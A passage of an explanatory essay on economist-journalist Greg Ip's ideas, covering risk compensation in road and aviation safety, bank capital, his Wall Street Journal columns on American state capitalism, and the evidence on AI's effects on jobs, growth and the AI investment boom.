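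The evidence on seat belts is stronger still. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, found that belts saved lives, though fewer than the government had estimated, with no significant sign of compensation. Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, repeated that work with data up to 2019. Deaths inside vehicles fell by 5 to 9 percent where police could stop a driver just for not wearing a belt. Deaths among pedestrians and cyclists did not clearly change in most of their tests. Some tests that gave populous states more weight showed an increase, so a little compensation remains possible.

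Antilock brakes, which stop the wheels from locking when a driver brakes hard, did much worse. Researchers at NHTSA, the American road-safety agency, found in 2009 that the brakes had "close to a zero net effect" on fatal crashes. According to Automotive Fleet's *ABS Reduces Crashes by 8% in Light Trucks*, cars with antilock brakes hit fewer pedestrians and had fewer collisions on wet roads, but more of them ran off the road. The brakes did prevent less serious crashes, cutting the overall crash rate by 6 percent in cars and 8 percent in light trucks.

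Ip accepts that seat belts save lives. As Collins (2017) summarizes his argument in *Greg Ip's Foolproof*, antilock brakes are different because they give drivers a feeling of control and let them go faster. A seat belt doesn't improve a car's performance, and a crash is still unpleasant for someone wearing one.

Electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, fits this explanation well. It often works without the driver noticing, according to NHTSA, so it does little to encourage speeding. The agency's earlier study found that it cut fatal run-off-road crashes by 36 percent in cars, and the agency put the reduction for light trucks at 70 percent.

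But overconfidence may not fully explain the antilock brakes' poor record. In their early years, they raised fatal run-off-road crashes in cars by 28 percent, according to Trailer/Body Builders' *ABS Doesn’t Reduce Fatalities, NHTSA Report Says*. The increase later shrank to 9 percent. Drivers may have used the unfamiliar brakes badly at first and then learned.

| Measure | Result | Offset |
|---|---|---|
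| Antilock brakes | Fatal crashes almost unchanged, all crashes down | Complete for deaths, partial for lesser crashes |
| Neck restraints in NASCAR racing | Serious driver injuries almost gone, more accidents per race | Partial |
| Seat-belt laws | Deaths inside vehicles down 5–9 percent | Little or none |
| Stability control | Fatal run-off-road crashes down 36 percent in cars | Too small to cancel the benefit |

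The evidence supports a modest version of Ip's thesis. Safety measures often change behavior, but the change rarely cancels the whole benefit. Ip does not claim that it always does. In his slides, he says that motorcycle helmet laws save lives with no offsetting change in behavior, while bicycle helmet laws do limited good and seem to discourage cycling.

### Why flying stays safe

If feeling safe makes people careless, lasting fear should make them careful. Ip's main example is aviation. Sparks writes in *Review of Foolproof* that car wrecks pose 1,330 times the risk of death that plane crashes do for a typical American. Plane crashes are rare and get enormous attention, so everyone in the industry has strong reasons to prevent the next one. Researchers whom Ip quotes describe people in aviation as "being a little bit scared all the time."

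His slides also show what can happen when that fear fades. One shows the wreckage of Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people, with the words "Airbus said their aircraft could never stall." The autopilot had disconnected, and the crew stalled the plane without realizing it.

Fear is only part of the explanation. Aircraft have backup systems, controllers keep them apart, and investigators publish the causes of crashes so that other airlines can learn. People can also fear the wrong danger, as Ip argues they do with nuclear power. By his figures, coal accidents killed 2,259 people in rich countries from 1970 to 2008, and nuclear accidents killed none. Those figures leave out the Soviet accident at Chernobyl, but they also leave out the many deaths caused by air pollution from coal.

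Ip therefore wants regulators to weigh a rule's drawbacks against its benefits. After a fatal crash in 1989, campaigners urged the Federal Aviation Administration to make parents buy seats for babies instead of holding them on their laps. The rule would have saved five lives in the air over a decade. But some families would have driven instead, causing an estimated 82 more deaths on the road, and the agency refused to adopt it.

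### Engineers, ecologists and useful failures

Ip divides the people who manage risk into engineers and ecologists. Engineers use expertise to make the economy and the environment safer and more stable. Ecologists expect people and nature to adapt to such efforts, with consequences that may be worse than the original problem. Kling places most mainstream economists among the engineers and Friedrich Hayek, the Austrian critic of central planning, among the ecologists.

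Most of the book's examples favor the ecologists, but Ip wants to "take the best of both." People without confidence take no risks, including useful ones such as starting a business. Deposit insurance shows what the engineers can offer. If savers believe the government will protect their money, they have no reason to rush to withdraw it, so the government may never have to pay. The insurance also gives them less reason to care what their bank does with the money, but abolishing it would bring back bank runs.

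Ip adopts the ecologists' tolerance for small failures. In a passage quoted in Reading the Markets' *Ip, Foolproof* (2015), he writes that the goal should be "to eliminate big disasters, not small ones." He would let some land flood, leave some infections untreated so that antibiotics keep working, and allow large banks to fail.

Some failures leave something useful behind. During the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, telecom companies borrowed billions of dollars to lay fiber-optic cables, and many went bankrupt. The bankrupt companies had built 63 percent of the transatlantic networks, 35 percent of the trans-Pacific ones and 39 percent of the capacity between the United States and Latin America. Other businesses later used the cables cheaply.

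That does not show that the boom was worth its cost, since other companies might have laid the cables later with less waste. Ip concedes that it is seldom obvious in advance whether a bubble will justify the bust. The telecom failures were tolerable partly because they did not bring down the banking system, whereas mortgage losses nearly did in 2008.

### The case for space

Ip's preferred remedy is space, meaning a margin that protects people even when their predictions are wrong. He would leave room between rivers and buildings, and between forests and homes. Flying is safe partly because controllers keep planes far apart.

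For a bank, space means capital, the part of its funding that belongs to shareholders and absorbs losses before depositors and lenders lose money. Suppose two banks each have $100 of loans. One has $4 of capital and $96 of debts, including deposits, and the other has $10 of capital and $90 of debts. If the loans lose 5 percent of their value, each bank has $95 left. The first is insolvent because it owes $1 more than it owns, while the second still has $5 of capital.

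Capital protects a bank even against losses nobody foresaw. Ip's example is the "London whale" affair of 2012, in which JPMorgan Chase's risk controls failed and the bank lost about $6 billion on derivatives. It had enough capital to survive. Hedging is less reliable because it passes the loss to another firm, which may fail in the same crisis.

But holding more capital lowers shareholders' returns. If each bank in the illustration earns $1 a year, shareholders make 25 percent on $4 of capital and only 10 percent on $10. Bankers therefore have a reason to keep capital low, or to move business to firms with looser rules.

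### Objections from reviewers

The Financial Times reviewed *Foolproof* in October 2015. The newspaper later named it one of the year's best books, according to the web page of its publisher, Hachette Book Group. Other reviewers admired the book's range but had doubts about its remedies.

Lynch found the book repetitive and thought Ip was sometimes attacking a straw man, because nobody believes that perfect safety is possible. Ip's slides contain a partial answer. Gifford Pinchot, the first head of the Forest Service, held that forest fires were "wholly within the control of men," and a senator who helped found the Fed said it was the country's duty to stop financial panics. But both statements predate *Foolproof* by about a century, and modern officials rarely promise so much.

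Lynch's better objection is that nobody can measure either quantity in Ip's proposal to maximize "the units of innovation we get per unit of instability." Collins adds that the formula sounds like something an engineer would suggest, and doubts that anyone could find the right balance by design. Ip can point to decisions, such as the one about babies on planes, that weigh deaths against deaths. He admits that the method gets "tricky" when officials must weigh lives against money, and it gives even less guidance on how many financial crises a country should accept in return for new technology.

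Evan Sparks, writing in the American Bankers Association's magazine, found Ip's recommendations for banks "a bit flat." Ip warns that very high capital requirements can drive risk into shadow banking, and says that preventing this "requires constant vigilance." Sparks's objection is fair, because Ip does not say how much capital is enough or who should watch the shadow lenders. Banks have an interest in arguing against higher requirements, but Sparks was asking for more detail.

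Sparks also wanted more about assets that seem safer than they are, and asked what would happen to Treasury bonds if the American government had a debt crisis. Silicon Valley Bank's failure in March 2023 showed that such bonds can endanger a bank even without a debt crisis. The government had not missed a payment on the bank's Treasury and government-backed mortgage bonds, but rising interest rates reduced their value and frightened depositors withdrew their money. Officials then protected all of the bank's depositors, including those with balances far above the insurance limit.

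## What has he argued as the Journal's chief economics commentator, including on AI and jobs?

Ip returned to the Journal in late January 2015, this time with a byline and room for his own opinions. He was to write a weekly column on economic trends, policy and ideas, covering the American and global economies, according to the announcement in Talking Biz News. He later also became deputy economics editor and helps oversee the paper's economic coverage, according to a Council on Foreign Relations biography. The Economic Strategy Group, a policy forum, also lists him as both chief economics commentator and deputy economics editor. In 2022 the Washington chapter of the Society of Professional Journalists gave him a Dateline award for his coverage of the capital.

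His column, Capital Account, belongs to the Journal's news side. An editorial board separate from the newsroom decides the newspaper's position, which appears in unsigned editorials. Ip signs his column and speaks for himself, and the Journal's website files his work under headings such as economy and tech, not opinion. The two sides sometimes criticize the same policy, as in August 2025, when both objected to the Trump administration's dealings with private companies. In *U.S. Capitalism with Chinese Characteristics*, Jared Bernstein, who had chaired President Biden's Council of Economic Advisers, praised Ip's column but thought the editorial board had "phoned it in."

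Ip also comments regularly on CNBC, National Public Radio and PBS, according to a biography from SIIA, a software industry association. In a PBS segment by Nawaz, Hudgins and Marlow on July 30, 2026, he explained why economic growth had slowed to 1.5 percent in the second quarter while consumer spending grew 3.2 percent. GDP measures production, so buying an imported refrigerator, or one that has sat in a warehouse since March, adds to spending without adding to that quarter's output.

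He was more critical of Kevin Warsh, the new Fed chairman, who wanted investors to react to economic data without officials' running commentary. Warsh told them to "play the ball, not the referee." Ip replied that the Fed is the most important player in the game, because it sets short-term interest rates. He said investors were starting to doubt Warsh, who had just said that inflation was too high and then left rates alone without explaining why. Vissing-Jorgensen's work on leaks suggests, however, that a Fed that says less keeps more freedom to change its mind.

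### State capitalism

Ip's best-known recent column on policy, *The U.S. Marches Toward State Capitalism With American Characteristics* (August 11, 2025), compared Trump's treatment of companies with the Chinese Communist Party's. A generation earlier, most people had expected China's economy to become more like America's, but Ip thought America's was becoming more like China's.

Trump had demanded the resignation of Intel's chief executive. The chipmakers Nvidia and AMD were to give Washington 15 percent of certain sales to China. Before letting Nippon Steel buy U.S. Steel, the government had obtained a "golden share," which lets it veto some of the company's decisions. Trump also planned to direct $1.5 trillion of investment that trading partners had promised. Ip called this state capitalism rather than socialism, in which the state owns the means of production. In a passage reprinted by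 the blog True Born Sons of Liberty (2025), he defined state capitalism as a hybrid in which the state guides nominally private companies.

Ip thought state capitalism had become possible because the public and both parties had lost faith in free markets. In a passage quoted in Englund Macro's *How we learned to love state capitalism* (2025), he wrote that chief executives had moved production abroad in pursuit of profit. He argued that this left the country with fewer factory workers, dependent on China for critical minerals, and short of investment in clean energy and semiconductors.

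Ip accepted these complaints but expected the proposed remedy to fail. He argued that governments allocate capital no better than markets do and usually add waste and cronyism. Russia, Brazil and France have grown much more slowly than the United States. Ip cited the economist Barry Naughton, who attributes even China's growth since 1979 to markets, and noted that this growth slowed as Xi Jinping reimposed state control.

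The international comparison is the weakest part of the case. Russia has been through wars and sanctions, and France differs from the United States in working hours and population growth as well as industrial policy. China's slowdown coincided with a property bust and a shrinking workforce. Naughton's evidence is more useful because it compares the state and market parts of one economy. Ip had made a similar argument about Chinese lending in his 2013 survey of globalization for The Economist.

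Bourne, an economist who favors free markets, wrote in *Industrial Policy was the Gateway Drug to Cronyism* that the column had set off "a bout of soul-searching." He blamed the industrial policies that came before Trump's deals. His view gained support later that month, when the government agreed to take about 10 percent of Intel, paying largely with grants that Congress had approved under Biden.

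Bernstein agreed with Ip about the danger and was surprised that so few people objected, but wondered whether there was "something useful in here somewhere." *Don’t Let Trump Define What State Capitalism Can Be*, in The New Republic, went further, arguing that a Democratic administration would probably have needed to intervene more too. *U.S. State Capitalism as a Response to Chinese State Capitalism* (2025), on a trade-law blog, distinguished between people who want to copy China's methods and those who want only to defend against them. The blogger preferred a different response to China altogether.

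John Gruber, who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball, called the headline euphemistic in *The Wall Street Journal Marches Toward Pravda With American Characteristics* (2025). But the Journal stated plainly in the line beneath it that Trump was imitating the Chinese Communist Party.

### Who gets the money

In "The Big Money in Today's Economy Is Going to Capital, Not Labor" (February 9, 2026), Ip wrote that profits had soared since the pandemic and share prices had risen even more, while average workers were making only marginal gains. The passage is reprinted in Law in Action's *The Brute Force of Capital* (2026).

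Ip warned that AI could push more of the economy's output toward capital. Workers' pay can rise even as their share of output falls. If output grows from $100 to $110 and workers' pay rises from $60 to $62, with owners receiving the rest, the workers' share falls from 60 percent to about 56 percent.

Ip's definition of capital is unusual because it includes "superstar employees" as well as businesses and shareholders. Official statistics count a star engineer's salary as labor income, so they may miss part of the change he describes. Many ordinary workers also own shares through their retirement accounts, but Ip said in the PBS interview that the typical family doesn't own enough to spend like the wealthy.

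### Too few robots

Ip had been writing about automation for years before chatbots. In May 2017, when many commentators were predicting mass unemployment, he argued that the country needed more automation. His Capital Account column, *Robots Aren't Destroying Enough Jobs*, was syndicated on Fox Business. Private employment had risen for 86 months in a row, the longest streak on record, and unemployment was down to 4.4 percent.

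His best evidence was weak productivity growth. If robots let 80 people make what 100 people used to make, output per worker rises by 25 percent. So if automation was displacing workers on a large scale, productivity should have been growing fast, but its growth was dismal in almost every sector, including manufacturing.

He also cited Rob Atkinson and John Wu of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an industry-supported think tank. They had studied occupations back to 1850 and found that, by their measure, the economy was creating and destroying jobs at the lowest rate on record. They used growing and shrinking occupations as a proxy for the effects of technology and other forces, so they could not isolate the effect of automation.

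Ip took his explanation from the economist William Baumol, who had died the week before. A Mozart string quartet still needs four musicians, as it did two centuries ago. If people spend half their money on factory goods, where productivity grows by 4 percent a year, and half on services, where it doesn't grow, overall productivity grows by 2 percent. If services come to take three-quarters of spending, growth falls to 1 percent, even though factories are improving as fast as before. The economist Dietrich Vollrath estimated that this process had taken half a percentage point off American productivity growth since the 1980s.

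Ip wanted businesses to use more robots, especially in sectors such as health care. Otherwise, he warned, labor shortages would push up wages and then prices, which "usually ends with recession." Unemployment did fall to 3.5 percent by late 2019, but inflation was still close to 2 percent, and the pandemic ended the expansion rather than rising prices. He was right, however, that mass unemployment was not imminent.

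### How lost jobs are replaced

In "The Most Joyless Tech Revolution Ever," from November 2025, Ip contrasted the 72 percent of Americans who were comfortable with new technology in 1995 with the 31 percent who were comfortable with AI. The comparison suggests that the public has become much warier of technology, but the two figures measure different things, since people may like new technology in general and still dislike AI.

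Three months later, Ip (2026) returned to the subject of jobs in *Tech Has Never Caused a Job Apocalypse. Don’t Bet on It Now*. He accepted that new technology always puts some people out of work, but argued that the economy more than makes up for the loss in three ways.

Some workers become more productive and better paid. An accountant who leaves routine reports to AI might serve 15 clients instead of 10. Ip's historical example is the spreadsheet, which reduced the number of bookkeepers in the 1980s but added even more accountants and financial analysts.

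Technology also makes new businesses possible. If AI makes software cheap to write, two people might build a booking service for dog groomers that wasn't worth building before, and then hire someone to sell it.

Finally, lower prices leave customers with money to spend elsewhere. If a million households each save $300 a year on tax preparation and spend it in restaurants, the restaurants take in another $300 million. At $75,000 of sales per worker, that would support 4,000 jobs.

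Cheaper production can even add jobs in the industry that automates. Suppose a program takes half as much labor to write, and its price halves. If customers buy twice as many programs, employment stays the same, and if they buy three times as many, it rises by half. Ip thought something like this was happening in software. Business spending on software had risen by 11 percent in a year, and the number of software developers was 5 percent higher in January 2026 than a year earlier, roughly the usual growth rate of the past 23 years. Boston University, in a notice about the column, said software employment was at a record high.

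The number of computer programmers, a separate occupation in the statistics, had fallen slightly, continuing a decades-long decline. Some of the growth in developers may reflect a change in job titles.

Ip's other examples are of uneven quality. Young computer science graduates earned 63 percent more than typical young graduates in 2024, up from 47 percent in 2009, but those earnings predate most of the AI systems that now write code. The number of employed translators and interpreters had risen by 73 percent since Google Translate launched in 2006. That figure excludes freelancers and includes interpreters in hospitals and courts, whom a website for translating text was unlikely to replace.

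### What newer data show

*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a later and broader assessment by Fed economists, found that AI's effects on the labor market were "small and somewhat mixed." The economists completed most of their analysis in June. Their finding fits Ip's view of the job market as a whole, though it can't confirm growth of 5 percent in a single occupation.

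They also found little effect on productivity so far, and thought the recent pickup in productivity probably had older causes. By the test Ip used in 2017, AI was not yet displacing workers on a large scale. But most firms were using AI lightly or not at all, which may be why the job market had held up. If so, Ip's three ways of replacing jobs haven't really been tested. AI has also improved a great deal since his January figures.

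Ip included the clearest warning sign, a fall in employment among young workers. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied payroll records and found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, fell by 6 percent in the three years after ChatGPT's release. Employment of older workers varied little with their exposure to AI, according to a research review by Brookings, a Washington think tank.

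Other researchers in the same review disagree about the cause. Eckhardt and Goldschlag found that unemployment had risen less in the more exposed occupations, though the government survey they used is too small to support firm conclusions about narrow age groups. Iscenko and Millet found that job advertisements had fallen more in exposed occupations, but that the decline began in 2022. The Fed started raising interest rates in March of that year, and ChatGPT appeared only at the end of it.

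### If AI can do the new jobs too

In all of Ip's historical examples, the technology could not do the other jobs open to people, but AI may be able to. A spreadsheet could do a bookkeeper's work but not an analyst's. An AI able to do most cognitive work could serve the accountant's extra clients and sell the dog groomers their booking service. Restaurants might still need people, but former accountants would compete for those jobs and hold down the pay. If AI can do an hour of bookkeeping for $5, few employers will pay a person much more than that.

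Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, is among those who take this possibility most seriously. *What impact will AI have on jobs and the economy?* (2026), his April 2026 interview on the podcast Clearer Thinking, covers what happens when labor is no longer the main bottleneck in production. In an earlier interview, quoted in Conversable Economist's *AI is Coming* (2025), he said governments might eventually have to tax the capital behind AI systems. His scenario is a more extreme version of the shift toward capital that worried Ip.

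In a 2026 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Tawil puts Korinek among the "alarmed." He puts Daron Acemoglu of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) among the "patient," who expect slower change, and David Autor, also of MIT, among the "excited," who see more promise for workers. Ip partly agrees with both Acemoglu and Autor, since he doubts that a collapse is near and expects technology to make many workers more valuable.

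Alex Tabarrok of George Mason University is closer still. He told Fortune (2026) that the United States creates about 5 million jobs a month and destroys about 4.8 million, and that AI would be "just another one of those sorts of changes." He also compared 40 percent unemployment to a three-day week. Both remove two-fifths of the work, but a three-day week spreads the loss over everyone, while unemployment leaves some people with no wages. Tabarrok's comparison therefore depends on who receives the income that AI produces.

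Charles Jones, a Stanford economist who went on leave in June 2026 to work for the AI company Anthropic, offers a way to connect the two positions. *AI与我们的经济未来* (Jones, 2026), the Chinese translation of his article "AI and Our Economic Future," treats production as a chain of tasks in which the weakest link limits output. If AI does 80 percent of a job instantly and a person still has to do the rest, output per person can rise at most fivefold. The person remains essential, as in Ip's examples. But once machines can also do the last fifth, that limit disappears and the person is no longer needed.

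Income per person has grown by an average of about 2 percent a year for 150 years. Jones thinks annual growth could exceed 5 percent if AI eventually automates nearly all the weak links. Incomes double in 35 years at 2 percent growth and in about 14 years at 5 percent. According to Conversable Economist (2026), his argument is a reason to expect only modest effects on growth for a decade or two.

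Most forecasters also expected gradual change in the spring of 2026. Pethokoukis's *Transformative AI Faces an Untransformed Economy* (2026) reports that about 80 percent of economists thought the world at the end of 2030 would look much like that of 2026. AI experts, expert forecasters and the public gave similar answers. Anthropic has published more dramatic scenarios. Its extreme scenario combines growth of 15.4 percent a year with unemployment of 12 percent overall and 18 percent among cognitive workers, according to the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026). The overall rate would be higher than in the recession after the 2008 crisis, but far lower than in the Great Depression.

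Ip's best answer to Korinek is that people sometimes want a human even when a machine could do the work. He points out that radiologists kept their jobs partly because patients and providers like having someone to explain medical images. In 2017 he made the same point about child care. This preference protects some jobs however capable AI becomes, but it gives little protection to people who write payroll software, because few customers care whether a person wrote it.

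### The AI boom and a possible bust

In May 2026 Ip still did not see a jobs crisis. In *AI Is Distorting Practically Everything About the Economy*, Ip (2026) argued that AI was making growth look better than it was and the job market look worse. Private employers were announcing fewer layoffs than a year earlier. But young people looking for a first job depend on hiring, which can be weak even when layoffs are low.

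Morgan Stanley expected the five largest builders of AI data centers to invest more than $800 billion in 2026 and $1.1 trillion in 2027, more than the projected defense budget. Ip estimated that the AI economy had grown by 31 percent in the first quarter and the rest of the economy by 0.1 percent, according to extracts in Wendy's *The AI hurricane*, a post on an investors' forum.

Ip then subtracted imports, which makes the country look less dependent on AI than those growth rates do. When an American company buys $100 of chips from Taiwan, investment and imports both rise by $100, so American GDP doesn't change. Computer spending contributed 1.7 percentage points of the first quarter's 2 percent growth before this adjustment and only 0.4 points after it. The rest of the economy therefore contributed about 1.6 points, so his figure of 0.1 percent probably makes it look too weak. Fed economists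 cited by Axios found a similar drop, from 0.75 points to 0.14, after subtracting imports.

Ip concluded that a collapse in AI investment might hurt less than people feared, because much of the lost production would be abroad. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, reached a similar conclusion in September, arguing that the resources now going to AI would not otherwise sit idle. Dayen (2026), in *Will an AI Slowdown Tank the Economy?*, by contrast, described AI investment as the only thing propping up the economy.

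Even after imports are subtracted, the AI boom poses a danger through the stock market. Ip told Nawaz in July that the boom had lifted share prices and kept wealthy people spending. If a bust wiped out $10 trillion in share value and households cut their spending by 3 cents for every dollar lost, they would spend $300 billion less, or nearly 1 percent of GDP. Wendy also warned that lenders might not get their money back, as happened after the dot-com boom.

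Deliberately slowing AI development to make it safer would raise some of the same economic questions, since it could also reduce investment and share prices. But Ip's February and May columns are about jobs, growth and markets, and his estimate of what a bust would cost does not settle whether governments should regulate AI or slow it down.
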